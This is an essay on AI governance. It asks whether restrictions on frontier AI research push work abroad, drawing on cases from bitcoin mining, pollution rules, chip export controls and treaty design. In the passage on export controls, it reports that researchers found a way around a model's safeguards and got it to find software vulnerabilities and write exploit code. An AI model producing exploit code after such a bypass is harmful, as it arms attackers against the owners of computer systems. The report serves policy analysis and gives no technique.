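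AI research resembles stem cell research in that scientists can collaborate across borders by email and regard the field as too promising to abandon. But frontier AI developers are mostly privately funded, so a limit on federal grants would hardly affect them. A ban on AI research would be closer to the German case, where stem cell research within the country shrank a great deal. Stem cell research also needed only a laboratory that a university could equip for a few million dollars, whereas a frontier training run needs a data centre that few host countries have.

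### Bitcoin mining after China's ban

Bitcoin mining is a closer comparison for AI hardware. Miners earn new coins by running specialised computers that repeat a simple calculation. The Chinese government cracked down on mining in June 2021. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance uses location data from mining pools, in which miners combine their computing power, to track where mining takes place worldwide.

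China's share of bitcoin mining had been falling for some time before the crackdown and stood at 46% in April 2021, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus*. It fell to zero in July and August. Rauchs, who led the centre's work on digital assets, reported that the American share rose from 16.8% to 35.4% between the end of April and the end of August, Kazakhstan's from 8.2% to 18.1%, and Russia's from 6.8% to 11%.

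Most of the change in those figures could come from China's share dropping out of the total, rather than from machines moving abroad. If China's 46% had vanished and nobody elsewhere had plugged in any new machines, the American share would still have risen to 31% (16.8 ÷ 0.54) and Kazakhstan's to 15%. Only a little machinery would need to have moved by the end of August to explain the rest.

In September China's recorded share jumped back to 22.29%, and it stayed around 20% until January 2022, according to CoinDesk's *Bitcoin Mining Appears to Have Survived Ban in China* (2022). The Block's *New data confirm that many Bitcoin miners kept operating in China* gives two possible explanations, that many miners returned abruptly or that they had never stopped and had hidden their location during the summer. The second seems more likely, because miners can easily route their connection through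 another country, and restarting a fifth of the world's mining capacity within a month would have been hard. The Cambridge centre said the data "strongly suggests that significant underground mining activity has formed", according to the South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year*. Small, scattered sites with their own electricity supply were the hardest for officials to find.

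The stronger evidence of relocation came later. By January 2022 the United States had 37.84% of the network and China 21.11%, according to Cambridge Judge Business School, and the network's total computing power had recovered and was heading for a new record. The American share had more than doubled since April 2021 while the total had not shrunk, so a large amount of machinery had started up in the United States, some of it from China and some of it new. Compared with China's earlier 46% share, a little under half of the banned mining continued in secret, and the rest reappeared abroad within about seven months.

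Bitcoin is a worst case for restriction in one respect, because its design automatically replaces lost activity. The network issued the same number of coins about every ten minutes, regardless of how many machines were competing. When Chinese miners switched off, every remaining miner earned more, which paid for expansion elsewhere. If a frontier AI laboratory closes, its rivals may gain customers and staff, but nothing guarantees that they will do the research it would have done.

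Each mining computer works almost independently, so an owner can scatter a thousand of them among warehouses and farm sheds. The chips in a frontier training run constantly exchange results over very fast links, so they are usually housed at one large site or a few connected ones. Covert mining is therefore a better guide to small AI experiments, or to running a finished model, than to frontier training. Mining does show that an industry can move tonnes of computing equipment across borders within months if it owns the equipment, electricity is available and no government stops it.

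### Factories and pollution rules

Economists have studied for decades whether strict pollution rules drive factories to "pollution havens". Dechezleprêtre and Sato reviewed the evidence in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (2017) and found that stricter rules can have statistically significant harmful effects on trade, employment, productivity and plant location, at least in the short run and especially in energy-intensive or heavily polluting industries. The effects were small compared with general trends in production. Transport costs, wages, skilled workers and closeness to customers mattered more to companies than the cost of complying.

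Estimates of carbon leakage come mostly from economic models, because nobody can observe what a steelworks would have emitted under different rules. In a review of 25 such studies, Branger and Quirion (2014) found that typical estimates ranged from 5% to 25%, with an average of 14%. At that average, if a group of countries cuts its emissions by 100 tonnes, emissions elsewhere rise by about 14 tonnes.

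This is the most encouraging evidence for regulators, and it rests on much more research than the stem cell and bitcoin cases. AI developers also have reasons to stay, such as investors, experienced colleagues and a reliable power supply. But the pollution rules in these studies usually added only a few per cent to a company's costs. The evidence is therefore relevant to a duty to test models or report incidents, which costs little compared with a training run, but it has little bearing on a ban, which leaves a company no lawful way to continue its main business at home. A steelworks is also harder to replace than a rented data centre, and its owners may keep it running for decades because they have already paid for it.

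### What AI companies have done so far

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in London that the company would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act but would stop operating in the EU if it could not. Two days later he said that OpenAI had no plans to leave. The act became law in 2024, OpenAI signed the Code of Practice for general-purpose models in 2025, and it still sells its products in Europe. Leaving would have cut off Europeans' access to ChatGPT but would not have moved OpenAI's main research, which it did in California.

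A company's threat to relocate can influence a law even if the company never acts on it, because legislators cannot easily tell whether it is serious. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, describes how governments compete to promote their own industries and how companies act strategically in that competition, sometimes by trying to shape the rules in their favor. The number of companies that leave may therefore understate how much the prospect of relocation weakens regulation.

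Manus, a company founded in China, released an AI agent of the same name in March 2025. The agent could carry out tasks such as research and programming with little supervision. That summer the company moved its headquarters to Singapore, took key engineers along and dismissed most of its remaining staff in China. In December the American company Meta agreed to buy it, reportedly for more than $2 billion. In January 2026 China's commerce ministry began to examine whether the sale complied with rules on technology exports and foreign investment. In March the authorities reportedly stopped two of the founders from leaving China, and in April the national planning agency prohibited the acquisition and told the parties to undo it.

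Manus could move within months because its product relied on other companies' models, so it needed engineers, software and money but no large computing cluster. It left mainly for foreign investment and customers, and no safety rule was involved. Beijing's response shows that a state can still act against a company that has moved its legal seat abroad, as long as the founders can be found in the home country. But the state may act late, as Beijing did, when the engineers had already been working in Singapore for most of a year.

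Large Chinese companies have moved training runs abroad while staying based in China. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, were training their newest models in data centres in South-East Asia, where they could use Nvidia chips that American export rules kept out of China. That June, The Wall Street Journal had described a smaller operation in which four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending the training data over the internet would have taken months and attracted attention. They trained a model on about 300 rented servers and planned to take the results home.

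These companies were avoiding a rule that restricted their access to chips; their own government had not forbidden the research. But the episode shows that a capable developer can train abroad without emigrating, provided that somebody there has chips to rent and the chips' country of origin permits it. Training is therefore easier to move than the heavy hardware suggests, and the data centre's owner is an obvious party to regulate.

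### Whether a government can stop a company leaving

The objection that research will move abroad usually assumes that a company is free to leave. In *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* (2026), Redwood Research, an American non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, disputes this for the most important case. Its four-step argument concerns a company that wants to escape the American government's influence completely, and so must move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property.

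1. The president can stop the chips. Advanced AI chips fall under American export controls, and taking one's own chips out of the country counts as an export.
2. The president can stop the money and the model weights. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) allows him to freeze assets and block transactions in which a foreign party has an interest, once he declares an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Neither power needs a new vote in Congress, and violators can go to prison.
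3. The company cannot leave in secret. It would have to coordinate hundreds or thousands of employees. Chip smugglers often work in batches of a few thousand, while a frontier company would need to move millions.
4. The company cannot afford to leave everything behind. It would lose its American investors and cloud providers, and any foreign bank or chip manufacturer that needs access to the United States would refuse to deal with it. If it took its weights illegally, the sudden appearance of a very capable model without a visible training run would give it away.

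Redwood expects that a president would use these powers, because both parties see AI leadership as a matter of national security. It compares a frontier company leaving to Lockheed Martin, the arms manufacturer, announcing a move to Canada. If this is right, American companies cannot credibly threaten to leave in order to prevent regulation.

The second step has the weakest legal basis. IEEPA does not let the president restrict the export of "informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exception when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. A company could argue that weights, or at least papers and code, are informational materials too. The Supreme Court has also ruled that the act does not authorise tariffs. Redwood replies that tariffs are taxes, whereas blocking a transaction is an absolute restriction, which is closer to what the act describes. The first and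 fourth steps do not depend on this dispute, and chip controls alone would probably be enough to keep a departing company from staying at the frontier.

However, this argument covers only part of the relocation problem. Redwood accepts that individuals could leave with their private money, but thinks their knowledge would not let them compete with the companies they had left. That is plausible for frontier training, but less plausible for research on better algorithms. By Barnett's estimates, eight H100s are enough for much of that research, and a dozen emigrants could rent that many almost anywhere.

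Gradual moves are harder to stop than sudden ones. A company could build its next data centre in the Gulf and the one after that in Norway, hire mainly in London, and let its American sites age. Redwood expects a political backlash against this as well, and notes that the company would still depend on American banks and suppliers. But each step would look like ordinary expansion. The Biden administration wrote a rule that would have made companies keep at least half their computing power in the United States, but the Trump administration rescinded it. In May 2025 the Trump administration also supported plans for a huge AI campus in Abu Dhabi with OpenAI as a customer. Officials who approve such projects one at a time may find after some years that a large share of the industry's chips is abroad.

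The greatest weakness in Redwood's case is that the government may not want to use its powers. Suppose Congress passes a strict safety law over a president's objections, and a company announces that it will train in a friendly country instead. The president could decide that training in an allied country on American chips is acceptable. A government might even welcome a departure, as some legislators would have been glad to see embryo research leave their states. Redwood's case is strongest when the executive wants the restriction, as it presumably would after signing a treaty.

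Few other states could do the same. China showed in the Manus case that it can keep people in the country and veto sales. Britain or France could block a takeover, but neither controls the supply of advanced chips or the world's main currency, so a company that left London or Paris could replace what it had lost. The argument is therefore reassuring mainly about the United States, where most frontier companies are based.

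### Abilities that spread without anyone moving

Research does not need to move abroad if a developer publishes its model's weights, because people there then already have the model. How much this matters depends on how far open models trail the best closed ones.

In November 2024, Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by about a year. In October 2025, using an index that combines many benchmarks, it put the average delay at about three months. In early 2026, it estimated that Chinese models, the best of which mostly have open weights, had taken seven months on average to match leading American ones, with a range of four to fourteen months. The figures differ because the methods and periods differ, and benchmarks may overstate the abilities of models trained with such tests in mind. All of these delays are short compared with the time it takes to negotiate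 a treaty. Epoch also found in 2025 that a model small enough to run on a single gaming graphics card could match what the best models had achieved 6 to 12 months earlier.

A country that halted its frontier research might stay ahead of foreign open models for longer than their present lag of about half a year. Followers catch up partly by reading the leaders' papers, hiring their staff and training on their models' answers. If the leaders stopped, the followers would have to make the next discoveries themselves, and we cannot infer from the present lag how quickly they would do so. We can use the lag to estimate how long a dangerous ability is likely to remain in the hands of a few companies once one of them has built it. Rules on safety testing and security at those companies have to work within that period, or else slow the followers too.

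### How much leakage a rule can tolerate

Some leakage does not make a rule useless. Let the risk from a country's AI research before the rule be 1, and let L be the share of the research that moves abroad because of it. The research that stays has *h* times its former risk, and the research that moves has *a* times its former risk, perhaps because the host country has weaker security or no inspectors. The risk after the rule is then

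h × (1 − L) + a × L

Suppose the rule halves the risk of research at home, so *h* is 0.5, and research that moves becomes one and a half times as risky, so *a* is 1.5. The total risk is then 0.5 × (1 − *L*) + 1.5 × *L* = 0.5 + *L*. Without the rule it is 1, so the rule lowers total risk only if *L* is below 0.5. If 14% of the research moves, the average that Branger and Quirion found for carbon, the risk falls to 0.64. If 70% moves, it rises to 1.2.

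In general, the rule breaks even when L equals (1 − h) ÷ (a − h).

| Effect on research at home | Effect on research that moves | Highest tolerable leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Risk halves | No riskier than before | Anything short of 100% |
| Risk halves | 1.5 times as risky | 50% |
| Risk halves | 3 times as risky | 20% |
| Risk falls by a tenth | 1.5 times as risky | 17% |
| Research stops completely | 1.5 times as risky | 67% |

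These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured *h*, *a* or L for frontier AI. They show that even a little leakage can make a weak rule do more harm than good, because the rule has little benefit to begin with. A ban that everyone at home obeys can withstand more leakage, but it also gives researchers the strongest reason to leave. Under China's ban on mining, nearly half the activity continued in secret and the rest moved abroad. If a ban on AI research had the same result, and all of the research became 1.5 times as risky, the total risk would rise by half.

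The formula also leaves out rivals that were already abroad. Suppose foreign projects carried as much risk as domestic ones before the rule, and the rule makes them 10% riskier because they hurry to take the lead. That adds 0.1 to the total, and the highest tolerable leakage in the main example falls from 50% to 40%. On the other hand, if moving delays a project by two years, safety researchers gain that time, which may outweigh the extra risk once the project resumes.

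L should also measure risk, not the number of companies or scientists. If one of five frontier companies moves abroad, that is 20% of the companies, but it may be most of the risk if that company is well ahead of the others. A hundred small firms could move abroad without changing the risk much.

A single figure for L also leaves out how much leakage varies between activities. Leakage is probably low for large training runs in the United States, as long as the government wants to prevent it and controls the chips. It could be high for research on algorithms, because small teams can do much of that work anywhere. A regulator who can choose what to restrict would therefore do better to start with large training runs.

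## Rules that reach across borders

A developer that trains its models abroad usually still needs something from other states, such as customers, chips, staff or trade. A government that controls one of these can attach conditions to it, and so regulate research outside its own territory. Such rules work only while the developer cannot get what it needs elsewhere.

| Legal means | What triggers it | Whom it binds | Main way around it |
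|---|---|---|---|
| Market access | A sale in the regulated market | The seller, wherever it is based | Sell elsewhere, or keep the model in-house |
| Chip controls | Use of a state's technology to make the chips | Chip makers, dealers and data-centre owners | Smuggling, hidden customers, chips from other sources |
| Deemed exports | Release of controlled technology to a foreigner | Whoever holds the technology | Publish it, or develop it in another country |
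| Certification of countries | A country's failure to meet a standard | Governments, under pressure from trade | Pass the required laws and leave them unenforced |
| Treaty clause on divided work | Any help with forbidden research | Every member state where somebody helps | Keep the whole project outside the member states |

### Access to the European market

Under Article 2 of the EU AI Act, a company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market must comply wherever it is based. A foreign provider of an AI system must also comply if people in the EU use the system's output. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models with orders and fines. For a company with worldwide revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fine is 3%, or $1.5 billion.

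Article 2 also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Suppose a company trains a model in Texas and uses it only to write code and run experiments for its own researchers. The company has placed nothing on the EU market, so the Commission has no clear power over it, even if the model is more capable than any on sale.

Recital 97, in the act's preamble, makes the position slightly less certain. It exempts a company's own model from the duties if the company uses it purely internally, does not need it to provide a product or service to others, and does not affect people's rights by using it. But it adds that models with systemic risk should always have to comply. A recital helps courts interpret a law but cannot create a duty by itself, so this addition probably does not cover a model that has no connection to Europe. If the company later sells the model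 there, the Commission can ask how the company developed it. If the company sells only a smaller model distilled from the internal one, the act may not cover the larger model.

A law could cover internal models if it applied to any model that could cause harm in the country. Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024), in *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, suggested that Britain cover companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the country. They intended this for emergencies, when regulators could not rely on credible safety assurances from their foreign counterparts. The British government's September 2026 update on AI policy listed no such bill. Britain could enforce such a law mainly against developers with offices in London, which several frontier developers have.

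### Whether European rules become global practice

The law professor Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules can spread without any foreign government adopting them. A company must meet the EU standard to sell in Europe. If making a separate version for other markets costs more than it saves, the company applies that standard everywhere. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold give the example of Apple, which switched its phone chargers to the USB-C plug worldwide after the EU made it compulsory.

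Training a frontier model is expensive, so a developer would rather not do it twice. If EU law requires a safety test during training, the developer will probably run the test on the one model it sells everywhere. Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung argued in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that at least parts of the EU's AI rules were likely to spread. Rules that apply after training are easier to confine to Europe, since a company can block European users or switch on a filter only for them.

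Companies have already separated the European market in this way. Lancieri and colleagues note that Meta and Apple delayed or avoided launching their latest models there, citing legal uncertainty. The researchers think a Brussels effect for AI is unlikely in the short to medium term, and they expect governments to insist on their own rules in areas such as computing infrastructure and training data.

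The withheld products are weaker evidence against the AI Act than they may appear. Apple said it postponed its AI features in Europe in 2024 because of the EU's competition rules for large digital platforms, and it released them there the following year. Meta's dispute was mainly about data protection law and the use of people's posts for training. These cases show that companies can withhold products from Europe when they object to a rule, but these rules were not about dangerous AI.

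The value of the market also limits how much a regulator can demand. Suppose a developer earns a profit of $2 billion a year in Europe. It would accept a testing requirement that costs $50 million, but it would leave the market rather than cancel a training run that it expects to earn $10 billion elsewhere. Market access is therefore a reasonable basis for testing and reporting duties but a poor one for a ban, particularly when companies hope to profit from using a powerful model themselves.

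### Chips made with American technology

American export controls apply to some chips that foreign companies make and that never enter the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, the controls can apply to a foreign-made item if its maker used certain American technology or software, or equipment derived from them.

1. A chip factory in Taiwan designs and makes its chips with the help of American software and machines.
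2. The rule treats the finished chips as subject to American export law because of how the factory made them.
3. The factory needs an American licence to ship advanced AI chips to a restricted destination or buyer.
4. If it ships them without one, the United States can fine it or cut it off from the software, machines and spare parts it needs.

The government can enforce the rule most easily against companies with American business to lose. In 2023 Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling hard drives to Huawei, a Chinese technology company under American sanctions. Seagate had made the drives abroad with equipment covered by the rule.

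The United States imposed broad controls on exports of AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. The changes were meant to close loopholes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. One loophole let a Chinese company buy chips through a subsidiary abroad. In guidance issued in May 2026, the Commerce Department's export control bureau told exporters to keep seeking licences for buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips are going (BIS, 2026).

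Smugglers have still moved many chips into China. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that they had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips in the previous year, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because smuggling is hard to observe. A developer who collected 140,000 chips in one place would have enough for a large training cluster, but that is difficult when smugglers sell in small batches.

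The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out chips in South-East Asian data centres, shows how slowly governments can trace a shipment across borders. American officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*, the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, asked Nvidia for records in May 2025 and inspected the company's sites with the Singapore police that June. In November 2026 the criminal investigation was still open. Singapore had looked into false declarations about servers sent to Malaysia, and Malaysia was checking whether anyone had sent chips on to other countries. Each government had part of the evidence, but none could trace the chips' whole route.

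Factories can also be deceived about their customers. In 2024 analysts took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a chip made by TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of most advanced chips. Another Chinese firm had apparently ordered it. Under a rule from early 2025, factories must presume that an advanced chip is restricted unless they can show otherwise. In November 2026 BIS narrowed the ways to rebut that presumption. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that designers headquartered in certain countries, including Israel, cannot qualify as "authorized", so they face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them individually. Better protection against hidden Chinese customers therefore burdens companies in a friendly country.

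### Renting chips in another country

Until November 2026, Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could often rent them abroad. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had long advised that a company selling computing power over the internet exports nothing, since it sends the customer no chip, software or technology. But BIS guidance to exporters did list one warning sign, a cloud provider that could not affirm that none of its users had headquarters in China.

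A new rule took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) described it as a way to stop companies evading the chip controls through data centres in third countries. Companies need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it provides, or will provide, large amounts of computing power to companies from Macau or any country under an American arms embargo, including China.

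- The duty can fall on a foreign data centre years after it bought its chips. If the centre takes on a restricted customer above the limit, it needs a licence for chips it already has, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).
- Suppliers must ask who the data centre's customers are. If the centre will not say, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out.
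- A restricted company cannot get around the rule by having somebody else train the model for it. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence, which means until mid-February 2027.
- Most shipments of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence whoever the final customer is. Recipients with American headquarters are exempt but must report monthly.

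The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is roughly the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it counts for about 15,800 units, and the limit is equal to about 760 H100s. At half their peak speed, 760 H100s would reach:

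- 10²⁴ FLOP, the ban in MIRI's draft treaty, in 15 days
- 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, in about five months
- 10²⁶ FLOP, the American states' threshold, in just over four years.

A Chinese company can therefore rent enough computing power for serious research without anyone needing a licence, but not enough for a frontier training run in reasonable time. The four engineers who flew to Malaysia with their training data in 2025 rented about 300 servers. If each server held eight H100s, as is usual, they used roughly three times the current limit. BIS counts data centres together when they share work, so splitting one training run among several sites does not avoid the limit. A company could still run unrelated experiments at several sites, each below the limit.

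The rule's legal basis is disputed. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS appears to be claiming wider authority than before, because it is regulating a service as well as the chips. BIS had lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, which would grant this power. The House of Representatives had passed the bill but the Senate had not, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. A data centre challenging the rule in court can ask why BIS wanted a new law if it already had the authority.

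Congress may also strengthen the controls on the chips themselves. By early December 2026 its leaders had agreed to attach three bills on chip exports to the annual defence bill, though neither chamber had yet passed the package (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bills, said one aim was to tag every exported chip so that officials can tell which country it is in. Tagging would help with smuggling but not with rented computing, since a rented chip stays where its owner declared it.

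The new control depends on who the customer is, and this is its most important feature for international safety rules. A Chinese hospital group that rents 1,000 H100s in Norway to study tumours triggers it, but an American company that trains a far more dangerous model in the same building does not. A safety treaty could use the same inspections and customer checks, but the licence would have to depend on the size or purpose of the training run.

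The United States briefly had a rule closer to that. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, issued in January 2025, put export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A companion rule extended the control to some models trained abroad on American-controlled chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, and the rule of November 2026 repealed it, including both controls on weights.

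### Foreign staff and foreign users

Export law can also restrict what people learn. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. A laboratory in California may therefore need a licence to show a Chinese engineer on site how to make certain chips. The rule does not cover permanent residents or published information.

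Deemed-export rules could greatly affect AI research, because foreigners do much of the work in American laboratories. But the rules bind only those who already have the technology. An engineer who returns to their home country can still work out the same method there, and the rules no longer apply to a method once a researcher publishes it.

In June 2026 the American government used export law to restrict access to a finished AI model. On 9 June the American developer Anthropic had released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defending computer systems. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model. The requirement covered access by every foreign person in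 the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans.

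Lutnick's letter relied on two legal grounds. The first was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown calls it unprecedented to use these grounds for a worldwide licence requirement that covers foreigners from every country.

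On 26 June a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners", and the foreign employees of both those partners and Anthropic, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. In the letter, quoted by Fortune (2026), Lutnick said Anthropic's work with the government had led to "significant progress". The Commerce Department lifted all the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It had also promised to give the government early access to its most capable models and to report serious failures of its safeguards quickly.

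It is unclear whether the order was lawful. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but the government backed down a week later. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the government's case weak. The deemed-export rule requires a release of technology, and a user who types a question and reads the answer never sees the model's weights, design or source code. The government could reply that users can train a rival model on enough answers. But competitors can sometimes reconstruct source code from ordinary finished software, the essay argues, and the rules do not treat giving a foreigner that software as a deemed export.

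The order was fast and covered users in every country without help from foreign governments, because Anthropic ran the model on computers it could control. It would not have worked on a model with open weights, and it did not affect similar abilities in other companies' products. When Anthropic tested weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, all of them could reproduce the single exploit in the Amazon report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but anyone with access to the report and the models could check it.

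Nationality was also a poor measure of danger. An American criminal could have misused Fable 5 as easily as a foreign one, and most of the people the order excluded wanted help with ordinary work. The order would have restricted research abroad more effectively if it had applied to the weights and training methods, which are what a foreign laboratory would need.

### Certifying whole countries

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed that an international organisation certify countries instead of companies.

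1. Governments agree on minimum standards for how a country regulates civilian AI.
2. The organisation checks whether each country's laws and regulators meet those standards.
3. Member states ban imports of goods that contain AI from uncertified countries, or whose makers relied on it. They could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips.

Each government would supervise its own developers, so the organisation would never need to read a company's code. If a government used weak rules to attract developers, those developers would lose access to foreign customers. The scheme leaves out military AI, so a state could still run a dangerous project through its armed forces. It also depends on customs officers recognising goods made with the help of uncertified AI.

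That last problem came up under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Article 4 bans members from trading these chemicals with non-members and from importing non-members' products that contain them, such as refrigerators. The negotiators also considered banning products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a solvent. In 1993 the members decided this was not feasible, because the finished boards carry no trace of how the factory cleaned them. A car designed with the help of an uncertified AI model would be just as hard to recognise.

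Every member of the United Nations has joined the Montreal Protocol, and the world has phased out about 99% of the chemicals it controls. The economist Scott Barrett has argued that the protocol's limits on trade with non-members made joining worthwhile once enough countries had joined, because outsiders were losing customers and suppliers. But richer members also paid developing countries to switch, and chemical companies found affordable substitutes. Nobody has cleanly separated the effect of the trade limits from these other causes. AI developers have no equivalent substitute to offer a government that wants superintelligence.

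Other countries could also detect violations of the treaty by measuring the air, which they cannot do for the training of an AI model. In 2018 scientists reported that the atmosphere contained more of the banned gas CFC-11 than lawful sources could explain. Measurements at stations in Korea and Japan traced a large part of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese authorities took action.

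The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a closer model for certification. The leading industrial countries set it up in 1989 to fight money laundering. Its experts assess each country's laws and how well they work. Countries with serious weaknesses go on a "grey list", and the few worst go on a "black list". The FATF cannot punish anyone. Most of the pressure on listed countries comes from banks, which check customers from those countries more carefully or stop serving them.

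Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021) that a country's capital inflows fall by an average of 7.6% of GDP after it is grey-listed. Matthew Collin and colleagues found a smaller effect in an earlier study of bank payments (2016). Listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments from abroad but sent about as many as before. The effect of listing is difficult to isolate because countries often have other economic troubles when they are listed.

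The threat of being listed does change laws. The political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries made terrorist financing a crime sooner than similar unlisted countries. In its own 2022 review, the FATF reported that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36% in 2012. But nearly all the countries it had assessed still did poorly or only moderately at making banks and businesses prevent money laundering in practice. A certified AI jurisdiction could likewise have a strong law but a regulator with too few staff to enforce it.

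For AI, chip makers and cloud companies could play the part that banks play for the FATF. There are few of them, American law already requires them to check their customers, and a developer in an uncertified country would find it hard to do without them. The inspectors who certify a country would need to look at results, such as what its regulator did about the last three large training runs.

### Work split between three countries

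Some projects span several countries. The notes on Article VIII of MIRI's draft treaty give the example of a company in one country whose employee in a second operates chips in a third. Suppose those countries are Canada, India and Brazil. If each country's ban covers only research on its own territory, the company can argue in Canada that the experiments ran in Brazil. The data centre can argue in Brazil that it only rented out machines, and the employee can argue in India that he only sent instructions.

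Paragraph 4 of Article VIII prevents this by forbidding each kind of help separately. Members may not fund, teach, publish, procure, host or supervise prohibited research, provide controlled tools or chips for it, or facilitate collaboration on it. Canada would have to stop the company from paying for the work, India would have to stop the researcher from doing it, and Brazil would have to stop the data centre from hosting it. Any one of these countries could end the project. Scher and colleagues included so many forms of help to make every state clearly responsible for the part within its jurisdiction.

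The clause matters most for small experiments. The draft already requires states to declare and monitor any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, and to give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, so inspectors should notice a large foreign training run even without the clause. A researcher who tests new training methods on eight rented chips is below that limit. Paragraph 4 still makes the rental unlawful, but somebody has to discover it. The host may see only encrypted traffic, while the Canadian tax office sees only a salary paid to a programmer in India, so the three governments would have to compare their records to find the project.

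The wording leaves open how much a helper has to know. A data centre's operator can host prohibited research without realising it, and a strict reading of "hosting" would make Brazil responsible for every customer who lies. The American rule on rented chips has a more workable test, under which being aware that something is highly probable counts as knowing it. A treaty could adopt that test and also require hosts to check their customers, so that a host could not avoid responsibility by asking no questions.

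If Brazil stays outside the treaty, Canada and India can still stop their part of the work, and the default under the draft would be to refuse to sell Brazil any more AI chips. But if the researcher moves to Brazil and finds a local investor, Canada and India may have no way to act. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers this explicitly by requiring each member to apply its criminal law to its own citizens wherever they are. The draft's Article VIII refers only to entities within a state's jurisdiction. Some governments would read this to include citizens abroad and others would not, and differences like this let research move.

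A shared prohibition also makes it easier to arrest people, because countries usually extradite a suspect only if the act is a crime in both. A scientist who breaks an American ban from a country that has no such ban is therefore fairly safe there, but would lose that protection if both countries had put the ban into their criminal law under a treaty.

### Conflict, retaliation and dependence

An extraterritorial rule can put a company under conflicting orders from two states. In June 1982 the Reagan administration banned foreign companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment based on American technology. Britain and France ordered their companies to deliver it anyway. The administration penalised several of the companies, but withdrew the ban that November after its closest allies refused to give way.

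Governments have since written laws to resist such rules. An EU regulation from 1996 forbids European companies from obeying certain American sanctions. When the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, the EU extended the regulation to cover them, but the French oil company Total and many others still left Iran to protect their American business. China adopted similar rules in 2021. A Malaysian data centre with Chinese customers and American chips may now have to choose which country's rules to break, and it would probably give up the customers more readily than the chips.

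States that object can also retaliate with their own controls. When BIS issued its rule on rented chips, the Chinese foreign ministry called it "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and promised to take necessary measures, according to Global News. An earlier example of such measures is from October 2025, when China announced that some foreign products would need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, made up as little as 0.1% of their value. This was China's version of the foreign direct product rule. Within weeks the two governments reached a truce. China suspended the requirement for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that had extended its export controls to companies at least half owned by firms on its restricted lists. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) set the US suspension to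 end on 9 November 2026.

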